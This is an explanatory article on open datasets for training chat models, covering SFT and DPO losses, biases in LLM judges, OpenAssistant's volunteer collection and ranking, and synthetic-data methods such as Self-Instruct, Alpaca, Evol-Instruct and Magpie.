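# Open instruction and preference datasets for chat models: OpenAssistant, UltraFeedback, instruction backtranslation and synthetic data

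## What data turns a language model into a chat model, and why were open versions needed?

Open instruction and preference datasets are public collections of examples for training chat models, which are AI systems like ChatGPT. The leading companies trained their early chat models on examples they paid people to write and compare, and kept most of those examples private. From early 2023, volunteers, academics and some companies built public substitutes.

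Every chat model starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. Given the question "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", a base model may well continue with "Why do tomatoes lose their flavour? Ten kitchen myths explained", because web pages often list one question after another. The model may have learned the facts needed for an answer, but it does not reliably answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is the training that closes this gap, and much of it uses two kinds of example.

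| | Prompt | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT pair | Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge? | An answer to reproduce: "Starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing, which makes the crumb hard. Keep bread at room temperature, or freeze it." |
| Preference pair | The same question | Chosen: the answer above. Rejected: "Bread goes stale because it dries out, so the fridge is a good place for it." |

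### From examples to a trained model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the example answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss, which training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(\dots)$ for the probability the model gives to $y_t$. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. The sum covers only the answer tokens. *Llama 2* (2023) reports setting the loss on prompt tokens to zero, so the model is trained to write answers but not users' questions.

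SFT has no use for a bad answer. Preference pairs do, and they are often easier to collect: people can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an excellent one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Its loss on one pair is

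$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that people prefer $y_w$, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so the scores have no natural zero.

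Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Their reward models predicted the choices of a held-out group of labellers 69.6% of the time, close to the roughly 73% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. Choices are harder to predict when the two answers are close in quality. Meta's annotators also marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and the company's helpfulness reward model matched their choices on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 55% of the pairs marked as negligible or unsure, which is barely better than chance.

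Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The chat model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Best-of-n sampling skips this training. The model generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective as PPO, reward minus a penalty for drift, and use a known result about it. The best possible model under that objective takes a reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solved for the reward $r$, this says that the reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus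 a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains goes into the reward-model loss in place of the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big), \qquad h_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios for the chosen and rejected answers, respectively. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, normally the SFT model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is now the probability of a whole answer.

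Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the chosen bread answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, so the wrong answer is more likely. Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both logs are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The gradient pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, each with weight $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. If a very large update moves both to −38, the log-ratios become +2 and −3, their difference is 5, and $\beta$ times 5 is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, the loss falls to 0.474 and the weight of the next push falls to 0.038. If the update had instead made the difference −5, the loss would be 0.974 and the weight 0.062, so DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly.

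The loss can fall while the good answer becomes less likely, provided the bad answer's log-probability drops faster. If both log-probabilities had dropped to −41, the log-ratios would be −1 and −6, so the difference would still be 5 and the loss still 0.474. DPO trains on the contrast between two answers, so a dataset builder has to think about the rejected answer as well as the chosen one.

In the 2023 experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. For open data, that four-point difference probably mattered less than the fact that DPO needs no sampling during training, so it can use a downloaded file of preference pairs. The answers in a public file usually come from a model other than the one being trained. When the model that wrote them is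 not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen answers, so that the reference model assigns such text a higher probability.

### How researchers measure the result

A request such as "write my landlord a polite letter" has no answer key, so researchers mostly use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The judge is mostly another language model (an LLM judge). AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 fixed instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the evaluated model and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo at the time, each answer every instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and a model compared with itself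 scores 50%.

That judge was biased toward longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9%; when they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate was 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the rankings after the correction were open ones trained on human or AI preferences, which fits the suspicion that their makers had been exploiting the bias. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone still raised one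 8-billion-parameter model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

Judges also tend to favour answers in a particular position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had judges compare two similar answers from the same model. All showed strong position bias, and most favoured whichever answer came first. Researchers now commonly shuffle the order or run each comparison both ways. The bias has shrunk more in some models than in others. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Qwen 3 8B picked the same position about 69% of the time.

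Formatting may now be the larger problem. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown headings and bullets. On a subsample, four of the judges picked the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

The 2026 results on length disagree. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any judge. Soumik found that three of the five judges clearly preferred answers padded to almost three times the length, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, whereas Soumik deliberately padded them, and a weak correlation across ordinary answers does not rule out that padding improves an answer's chances. Soumik's effect sizes need some caution because one passage of the paper states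 that every judge preferred concise answers, which contradicts the paper's own figures.

All this makes win rates hard to carry from one paper to another. A win rate belongs to a particular judge, judge prompt, reference model and set of questions, and a change in any of them changes the number:

- **Reference model.** Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, let 22 models take turns as the reference and found that this choice affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did. The strongest and weakest models made the worst references, since a model that beats everyone on most questions reveals little about how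 the others compare.
- **Judge.** Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared a Gemini judge with two Claude Sonnet judges on the same ten models. They put about 18% to 29% of the model pairs in opposite order.
- **Judge prompt.** Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries. DPO won 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under one that also asked which summary was more concise. People gave it 58%.

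So comparing a score of 60% from 2023 with one of 40% from 2026 doesn't show which model is better. Differences within one experiment that uses the same judge and reference throughout are much more reliable.

### What was open in early 2023

OpenAI had published its training method a year earlier. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team ran PPO against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released samples of the models' output, but did not release the contractors' answers or rankings.

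Most open instruction sets of the time were academic test sets with instructions added. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension and wrote ten instruction templates for each. Their model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, extended the idea to more than 1,600 tasks. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) counts 876 of these tasks in English and scores answers by their word overlap with a reference answer.

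Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on roughly a million FLAN examples, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time. Even a model trained only on the 13,000 or so prompts of the SFT stage did slightly better than the FLAN model. They attribute the gap to a difference in tasks. Academics like classification and question answering because a program can mark the answers, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison does favour InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same kind of customer as its training prompts, but those prompts were real requests from the kind of users the model was meant to serve.

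Some preference data was already public. Anthropic had released about 166,000 comparisons of assistant dialogues, and a set drawn from the question site Stack Exchange had over a million. Meta used these to start training its reward models in 2023, then collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own for Llama 2 Chat, with longer conversations on average than the public sets. For SFT, it set aside millions of third-party examples and got better results from 27,540 that it had commissioned. Meta could also add new comparisons as its model changed, which a fixed public dataset doesn't allow. Its annotators worked in weekly batches on answers from the latest version, because a reward model loses accuracy once the chat model starts writing differently.

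Llama 2 also shows how open weights differ from open data. Open weights let anyone download a model's trained parameters, run the model and train it further, while open data lets anyone download the examples it was trained on. Meta released Llama 2's weights but not its annotations. Weights alone are very useful to researchers. For example, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used only open-weight models so that no company could change a model halfway through the study. But someone with only the weights cannot repeat the post-training, test the effect of removing a bad batch of examples, or search the training data for benchmark questions.

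The substitutes came from four sources. Volunteers wrote and ranked conversations for OpenAssistant, whose organisers, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023), objected in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a few well-funded laboratories had a monopoly on good data. Other projects, such as Stanford's Alpaca, had a stronger model write the answers. Instruction backtranslation starts with text that people had already put on the web and has a model write an instruction that the text would answer. For preference pairs, UltraFeedback and its successors used AI feedback, with scores from a model instead of a person. The private advantage has lasted longest in preference data. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training, that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones for SFT, while the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

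## How did volunteers build OpenAssistant, and what was it worth?

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. In January 2023, with legal help from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open AI datasets, its organizers opened a website where anyone could write or judge messages for the project. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, and the first dataset, usually called OASST1, came out that April.

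### How a conversation grew

The website stored each conversation as a tree, with the opening prompt as the root and each reply attached to the message it answers. Volunteers wrote messages as both the user (the "prompter") and the assistant. Any path down from the root reads as an ordinary conversation, so it can serve as an SFT example. Where several assistant replies answer the same message, ranking them gives preference pairs.

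Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, the question about bread in the fridge gets two answers, each answer gets one follow-up question, and each follow-up gets two answers. That makes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages, the target size for a tree, with four complete conversations and three pairs of competing answers. The organisers changed the settings during collection, so some real trees have other shapes.

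The OpenAssistant site gave volunteers one small task at a time, so nobody had to write a whole conversation, and the work of someone who left after five minutes was still usable.

| Task | What the volunteer did |
|---|---|
| Create a prompt | Wrote the opening message of a new tree |
| Reply as the assistant | Wrote a helpful answer, often after looking things up |
| Reply as the prompter | Wrote the user's next message, such as a follow-up question or a change of direction |
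| Label a message | Marked spam and rule violations, and rated qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale |
| Rank replies | Put competing assistant replies to one message in order |

Three volunteers first checked each new prompt for spam and other problems. Prompts that passed entered a lottery, because writing opening prompts was very popular and the site could grow only a limited number of conversation trees at once. When the lottery picked a prompt, its tree entered the "growing" state, and volunteers supplied replies, labels and rankings until the tree reached its target size.

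Most prompts never became complete trees. The project's final release, described in OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, has 70,642 trees. Of these, 13,854 were complete and 44,550 were still waiting in the lottery. Another 3,089 were halted under the moderation rules, and 1,708 had stopped growing because their messages were poor.

Volunteers earned points, which counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. They earned more for an assistant reply than for an opening prompt, and many of the points for a reply depended on other volunteers later ranking it highly. They lost points for spam. Moderators had a separate "Trollboard" of the users with the most down-votes, reports and negative labels, which helped a small team find the worst accounts among thousands.

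The site automatically removed messages that several users had flagged as spam and halted a tree once more than 25 people had declined to reply to one of its messages. Messages with labels such as hate speech or personal information went to a human moderator. Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is, gave deleted messages an average score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for messages that stayed. Both averages are low, so toxicity probably explains only a small part of the deletions. Moderators also removed messages for factual errors or bad grammar, and deleting a message also deleted every reply beneath it.

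The guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Volunteers were to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above a wrong one. They were also supposed to keep answers concise and ignore length when ranking, although the page for writing replies had a progress bar that encouraged longer ones. The rules forbade pasting text from ChatGPT. The organisers banned people they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but they concede that these checks can't have caught everything.

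### How the site merged conflicting rankings

People often disagree about which answer is best, so several volunteers ranked each set of replies and the software merged their rankings. A majority of three volunteers can decide between two replies, but with three or more replies, different majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no clear winner.

Suppose nine volunteers rank replies A, B and C to the bread question. Four of them put A first, then B, then C. Three prefer B, then C, then A, and the other two prefer C, then A, then B. Counting each pair of replies separately gives:

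| Comparison | Volunteers who agree | Volunteers who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| B is better than C | 7 | 2 |
| A is better than B | 6 | 3 |
| C is better than A | 5 | 4 |

Every reply loses to one of the others, so there is no obvious winner. OpenAssistant used a variant of "ranked pairs", a voting method from the economist Nicolaus Tideman. It goes through the comparisons from the most lopsided to the closest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Here it accepts that B beats C, then that A beats B. Those two results already place A above C, so it rejects the last comparison, in which C beats A. The merged ranking is A, B, C.

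A reward model would then train on three pairs, including one with A as the chosen answer and C as the rejected one, even though five of the nine volunteers preferred C to A. The merged rank doesn't show how close the vote was. This example uses nine volunteers to keep the arithmetic simple, but the listed settings asked for only three rankings. With three volunteers, every comparison in a circle is decided 2–1, so the vote counts give no reason to drop one comparison rather than another, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

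### What the volunteers produced

OASST1 contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Assistant replies make up 69,614 of the messages. Models wrote 8,576 messages, which the dataset marks as synthetic, and people submitted the rest. The messages form 66,497 conversation trees, but 52,159 of these contain only an unanswered prompt. The 10,968 complete trees hold 92,365 messages, or about eight each.

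In the complete trees of OpenAssistant's final release, 48% of messages are in English and 21% in Spanish. The project started among English-speaking machine learning enthusiasts, and well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking community then publicised it. Many of the other languages have far too few messages to train on, such as Korean with 24 and Swedish with one.

A small number of very active volunteers wrote a large share of the text, and most contributors were probably young men. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed 226 volunteers through the project's Discord chat server. Of these, 201 were men and 10 were women, and the median age was 26. Fewer than 2% of all volunteers answered, so the exact proportions are unreliable, but the direction of the skew is hard to doubt. It matters most for the rankings, which train a model to favor what these volunteers liked.

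### What models gained from it

Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-12B, a small open base model with 12 billion parameters, on the volunteers' writing. They then asked people to compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Leaving out ties, the OpenAssistant model won 48.3% of the time, which would put it almost level with ChatGPT.

The gap between OpenAssistant and ChatGPT was probably wider than the 7,042 comparisons suggested. They came from 348 submissions of about twenty comparisons each, and the stated margin of error of 1.28 points is what you get if you treat every comparison as independent. A larger OpenAssistant model did clearly worse than ChatGPT on MT-Bench, an outside test in which GPT-4 marks answers to a set of questions out of ten. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), that model, built on Meta's LLaMA-30B, scored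 6.41 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94.

Another team got similar results from a small part of the data. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to fine-tune large models with less memory and used it to train a family of models called Guanaco on OASST1. The team kept only the top-ranked reply at each level of a conversation tree, leaving about 9,000 examples. They then ran plain SFT, with no reward model or reinforcement learning, so the volunteers' rankings were used only to filter the data.

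*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists the scores on an early version of AlpacaEval. The paper uses OpenAssistant answers as seed data for its own method. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against reference answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The first three models in the table use the same size of LLaMA, called either 30B or 33B.

| Model | Training data | Win rate |
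|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant SFT 33B | OpenAssistant conversations | 54.97% |
| OpenAssistant RLHF 33B | The same source, plus reinforcement learning from the rankings | 66.52% |
| Guanaco 33B | About 9,000 selected OpenAssistant examples | 65.96% |
| Vicuna 33B | Conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared | 88.99% |
| ChatGPT | Private | 89.37% |

On AlpacaEval, Guanaco beat OpenAssistant's own SFT model by 11 points and almost matched the version further trained with reinforcement learning. Guanaco used the volunteers' rankings to select the answers it trained on, and the reinforcement learning version used them to train a reward model, so the rankings seem to have been more useful than the extra text. But separate teams trained Guanaco and the OpenAssistant models with different methods, and this version of AlpacaEval didn't correct for the judge's bias toward long answers, so some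 of the gain may just come from length.

Guanaco's advantage looks smaller for two reasons. The leaderboard lists 161,000 training examples for the OpenAssistant models, but that is the number of messages in the dataset. More than half are prompts, and at most 69,614 are answers that a model could learn to write. The gap between Guanaco and OpenAssistant was also small on other tests. Guanaco-33B scored 6.53 on MT-Bench, 0.12 more than the OpenAssistant model. On a set of 80 questions graded by GPT-4, Guanaco-33B got 97.8% of ChatGPT's score and OpenAssistant's RLHF model got 94.9%, with margins of error of about 4.5 points on each. So careful selection with simple training did about as well as the full recipe, but there isn't good evidence that it did better.

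*QLoRA* provides the fairest measure of the dataset itself, because the researchers trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on several datasets in the same way. On the 80 questions, the model trained on the OpenAssistant selection reached 90.4% of ChatGPT's score, compared with 69.4% for Alpaca's model-written answers, 62.5% for the preferred answers from Anthropic's public comparisons, and 47.0% for a later version of the FLAN collection of academic tasks. These gaps are much wider than the margins of error.

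The volunteers' conversations taught the model how to answer people, but they did not improve its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The FLAN data did better on this test, raising the score from 46.9% to 51.4%, while the OpenAssistant data lowered it slightly to 46.4%.

However, human writing alone didn't close the gap to ChatGPT, as the project's later models show. The team used about 88,000 examples to train a 40-billion-parameter model built on the open Falcon base model. Only a third came from OpenAssistant. Almost 17,000 were ChatGPT conversations from the collection used for Vicuna, and another 9,510 were programming examples that an OpenAI model wrote.

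### Open human data after OpenAssistant

Yannic Kilcher, a founder of the project, announced its end in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's *open assistant*, the team pointed out that others were already training on the dataset, but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderating the site. JuliaBonita's *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, posted on GitHub, complained of poor leadership and communication. A reply, apparently from a team member, said that the founders had jobs and other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

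The second release, which LAION describes as the final one, includes data up to 5 November 2023. Its complete trees contain 135,174 messages, nearly 43,000 more than in the first release. Volunteers produced the first 92,000 in about three months, when public excitement about ChatGPT was at its height. As that excitement faded, they added the rest over about seven months, at roughly a fifth of the earlier pace.

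Databricks, a data software company, relied on its staff instead of volunteers. In March and April 2023, more than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers for a dataset called Dolly. They covered tasks such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions, and the company told them not to use AI to write the answers. Databricks released Dolly under a licence that allows commercial use. The dataset has one answer per prompt and no rankings, so it is SFT data only. OpenAssistant's Falcon model used 14,250 of its examples. Hugging Face, which hosts most open datasets, later bought about 10,000 human-written examples from a contractor and published them as No Robots.

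It's much easier to get people to use a chatbot than to write training examples for one, and two large datasets are logs of that use. WildChat contains about a million conversations, collected by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who explicitly agreed to have their chats recorded and published. LMSYS-Chat-1M has another million, from people who talked to 25 models on the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena websites in 2023. Those users consented through the sites' terms of use, which is weaker consent because many people don't read such terms. Anyone who downloads LMSYS-Chat-1M must accept a licence that forbids passing it on.

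The prompts in these logs come from real users, so they are better than most collections for learning what people ask for. But models wrote the answers, so training on them is distillation. The million-conversation files also don't record which answer a user preferred. LMSYS separately published 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with people's votes, and larger sets followed.

NVIDIA has done the most to fill the gap in carefully collected preference data. For HelpSteer2 (2024), it collected about 10,000 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and two answers to each, mostly from models. At least three paid annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For a later addition, HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators compared the two answers directly, said how much better one was, and explained why in writing. HelpSteer3-Preference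 (2025) has more than 40,000 comparisons, on subjects including programming and science, and in several languages. All of these datasets allow commercial use.

Unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, NVIDIA's paid annotators for HelpSteer2 judged answers and left almost all of the writing to models. HelpSteer2 also has separate scores for qualities that a single ranking combines, so a researcher can check, for example, whether annotators rated an answer as helpful merely because it was long.

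Open human preference data is still scarce, though perhaps not as scarce as Lambert claims in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He writes there that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data released together with the methods used to collect it. In the slides for *Lecture 8* of his course, he says instead that "very few" open models meet this standard, and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

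The cautious claim, that there is a shortage, is right, but OpenAssistant is a counterexample to the stronger one. The project published its rankings, its instructions to volunteers and its data-collection software, and trained a model on the rankings with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The European Open Source AI Index lists its data, model weights and training code as public. One could still defend the stronger claim by counting only recent models, or by excluding the RLHF model because Meta had released its LLaMA base under a non-commercial licence. But OpenAssistant dates from 2023, and having to go back that far for an example shows that there is a shortage.

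One reason is the price of human preference data. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, and much of the data from the first weeks may be unusable. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution says that the data is too expensive even for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit backed by a billionaire's estate. Buyers may also be unable to share the data, because standard contract terms often forbid publication. People's judgements of AI answers have also become a product. Chatbot Arena, now a company called Arena, sells companies such comparisons of their models, and Lambert puts its annual revenue in 2026 at about $100 million.

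Published comparisons also become outdated quickly, which is why Meta kept collecting new ones as Llama 2 Chat changed. A team without a contractor has to train on people's judgments of another model's answers or use an AI to judge its own model's answers.

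## What does a model learn from a stronger model's answers, and who may use them?

A model can write thousands of training examples for a few dollars, so models now write most open supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. Researchers call it distillation when one model, the student, trains on the output of another, the teacher. The methods differ mainly in where the prompts come from, because answering a prompt takes only one more request to the teacher.

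### Growing prompts from a few examples

The method that many others copied had no stronger teacher at all. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the base version of GPT-3 write its own training data. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks with one worked example each, and then ran a loop:

1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and have it write new ones.
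2. Have GPT-3 decide whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as labelling a review as positive or negative.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input for the task and then the output. For classification tasks, reverse the order, so that GPT-3 picks a label first and then writes an input to fit it. Without this step, the inputs for a grammar-checking task were mostly sentences with no mistakes.
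4. Filter the results and add the new instructions that pass to the pool.

The filter kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction in the pool was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Write a poem about a cat" and "Write a poem about a dog" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the filter drops the second one. "Compose some verses about a cat" shares only three words with the first and scores 0.5, so the filter keeps it, although it asks for the same thing.

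The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and many of the examples were wrong. When one author checked 200 of them, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on 119 unseen academic tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT model. GPT-3 can't have learned many new facts from text it wrote itself. Before fine-tuning, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop, so it probably learned to answer the question and then stop.

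*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the loop but used a stronger model to generate the data. The Stanford team had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which could already follow instructions, write training examples for Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. According to the notes published with the code, they simplified the process by requesting twenty instructions at a time, no longer treating classification tasks separately, and keeping one example per instruction. Generating 52,000 examples cost under $500, and training cost under $100.

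The five student authors then compared the two models' answers blind. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher, text-davinci-003, won 89. But the students also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, decades after Dodoma had replaced it.

### Real users, simulated users and harder prompts

Each Alpaca example has one question and one answer. Longer conversations were available for free on ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 of these conversations, after removing low-quality ones and splitting long ones. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. GPT-4 then scored both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The headline claim of "90% ChatGPT quality" came from this result,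 although LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote. LMSYS released Vicuna's weights but had no plans to release the conversations, so other teams collected their own copies from ShareGPT.

For UltraChat, described in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) had one copy of ChatGPT ask questions in place of a human user and another copy answer. The opening question sets the conversation's subject, so they put most of their effort into varying it. For factual questions, ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, ten questions per subtopic, and ten more based on each of those questions, for a total of roughly 100,000 to 165,000. They got more questions about 10,000 people, places and things that often appear in Wikipedia. Other conversations began with a writing task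 or a passage from the web.

When given only the conversation so far, the model copy simulating the user often slipped into the role of the assistant instead of asking questions. The team fixed this by giving it a personality to play and, in writing tasks, reminding it of the goal. They also filtered out excessive thank-yous.

UltraChat has almost 1.5 million dialogues, about twenty times as many as Vicuna's training set. ChatGPT, acting as judge, gave a LLaMA model trained on UltraChat 9.02 out of 10 and Vicuna 8.96. Scores varied by almost a full point from one question to the next, so the 0.06 gap is probably noise.

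Evol-Instruct, the method behind the WizardLM model, makes existing prompts harder. In each round, ChatGPT rewrites a prompt in one of six ways, picked at random. Five of them add difficulty: a new constraint, more depth, more specific wording, extra reasoning steps, or a complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth produces a new and rarer prompt in the same field. For example, adding a constraint might turn "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" into "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge, and why doesn't the freezer have the same effect?" Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because *WizardLM* (2023) warns that too many extremely complex prompts would make the trained model worse in general.

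ChatGPT answers each new prompt, and a few rules filter out failures. One removes rewrites that add nothing to the original prompt. Another removes prompts whose answers contain "sorry" and have fewer than 80 words, because such an answer suggests that the prompt was too hard. Four rounds of rewriting turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into 250,000.

When the two models were trained on equal amounts of data, people preferred WizardLM to Vicuna by 12.4 points on WizardLM's test questions and 3.8 points on Vicuna's. WizardLM won less often than ChatGPT overall, 28.0% to 40.8%, but more often on the hardest questions, 42.9% to 35.0%. It would be surprising for a 7-billion-parameter student to beat its own teacher on those questions. The whole test has only 218 questions, and wrong answers to harder questions are more difficult for the ten annotators to notice.

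### Getting a chat model to write the user's message

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) generated questions without seed tasks, topics or rewriting. A chat model receives its input in a fixed template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers gave Llama 3's chat models only the first marker, and the models continued it with text that was likely to come next, which is something a user would ask. They then sent each question back in the full template to get an answer. This method requires control over the exact input, so it suits models with open weights.

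It's a little surprising that this works, because developers often train chat models to predict only the answers, as Meta did with Llama 2. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models still retain some memory of the instructions in their training data, but leave the question open. The base model's web training data also contained many questions, which may be enough to explain the result.

A thousand examples cost about $0.12 in rented computing power with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the teacher, and about $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of the Llama 3 8B base model on their data and on older public datasets. The table compares the models' scores on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems.

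| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, with Llama 3 8B as teacher | 100,000 | 7.2% | not reported |
| UltraChat (cleaned subset) | 208,000 | 8.3% | 50.6% |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5% | 42.9% |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7% | 48.7% |
| Magpie, with Llama 3 8B as teacher | 300,000 | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Magpie, with Llama 3 70B as teacher | 300,000 | 25.1% | 47.9% |
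| Meta's own post-training | over 10 million | 22.9% | 71.7% |

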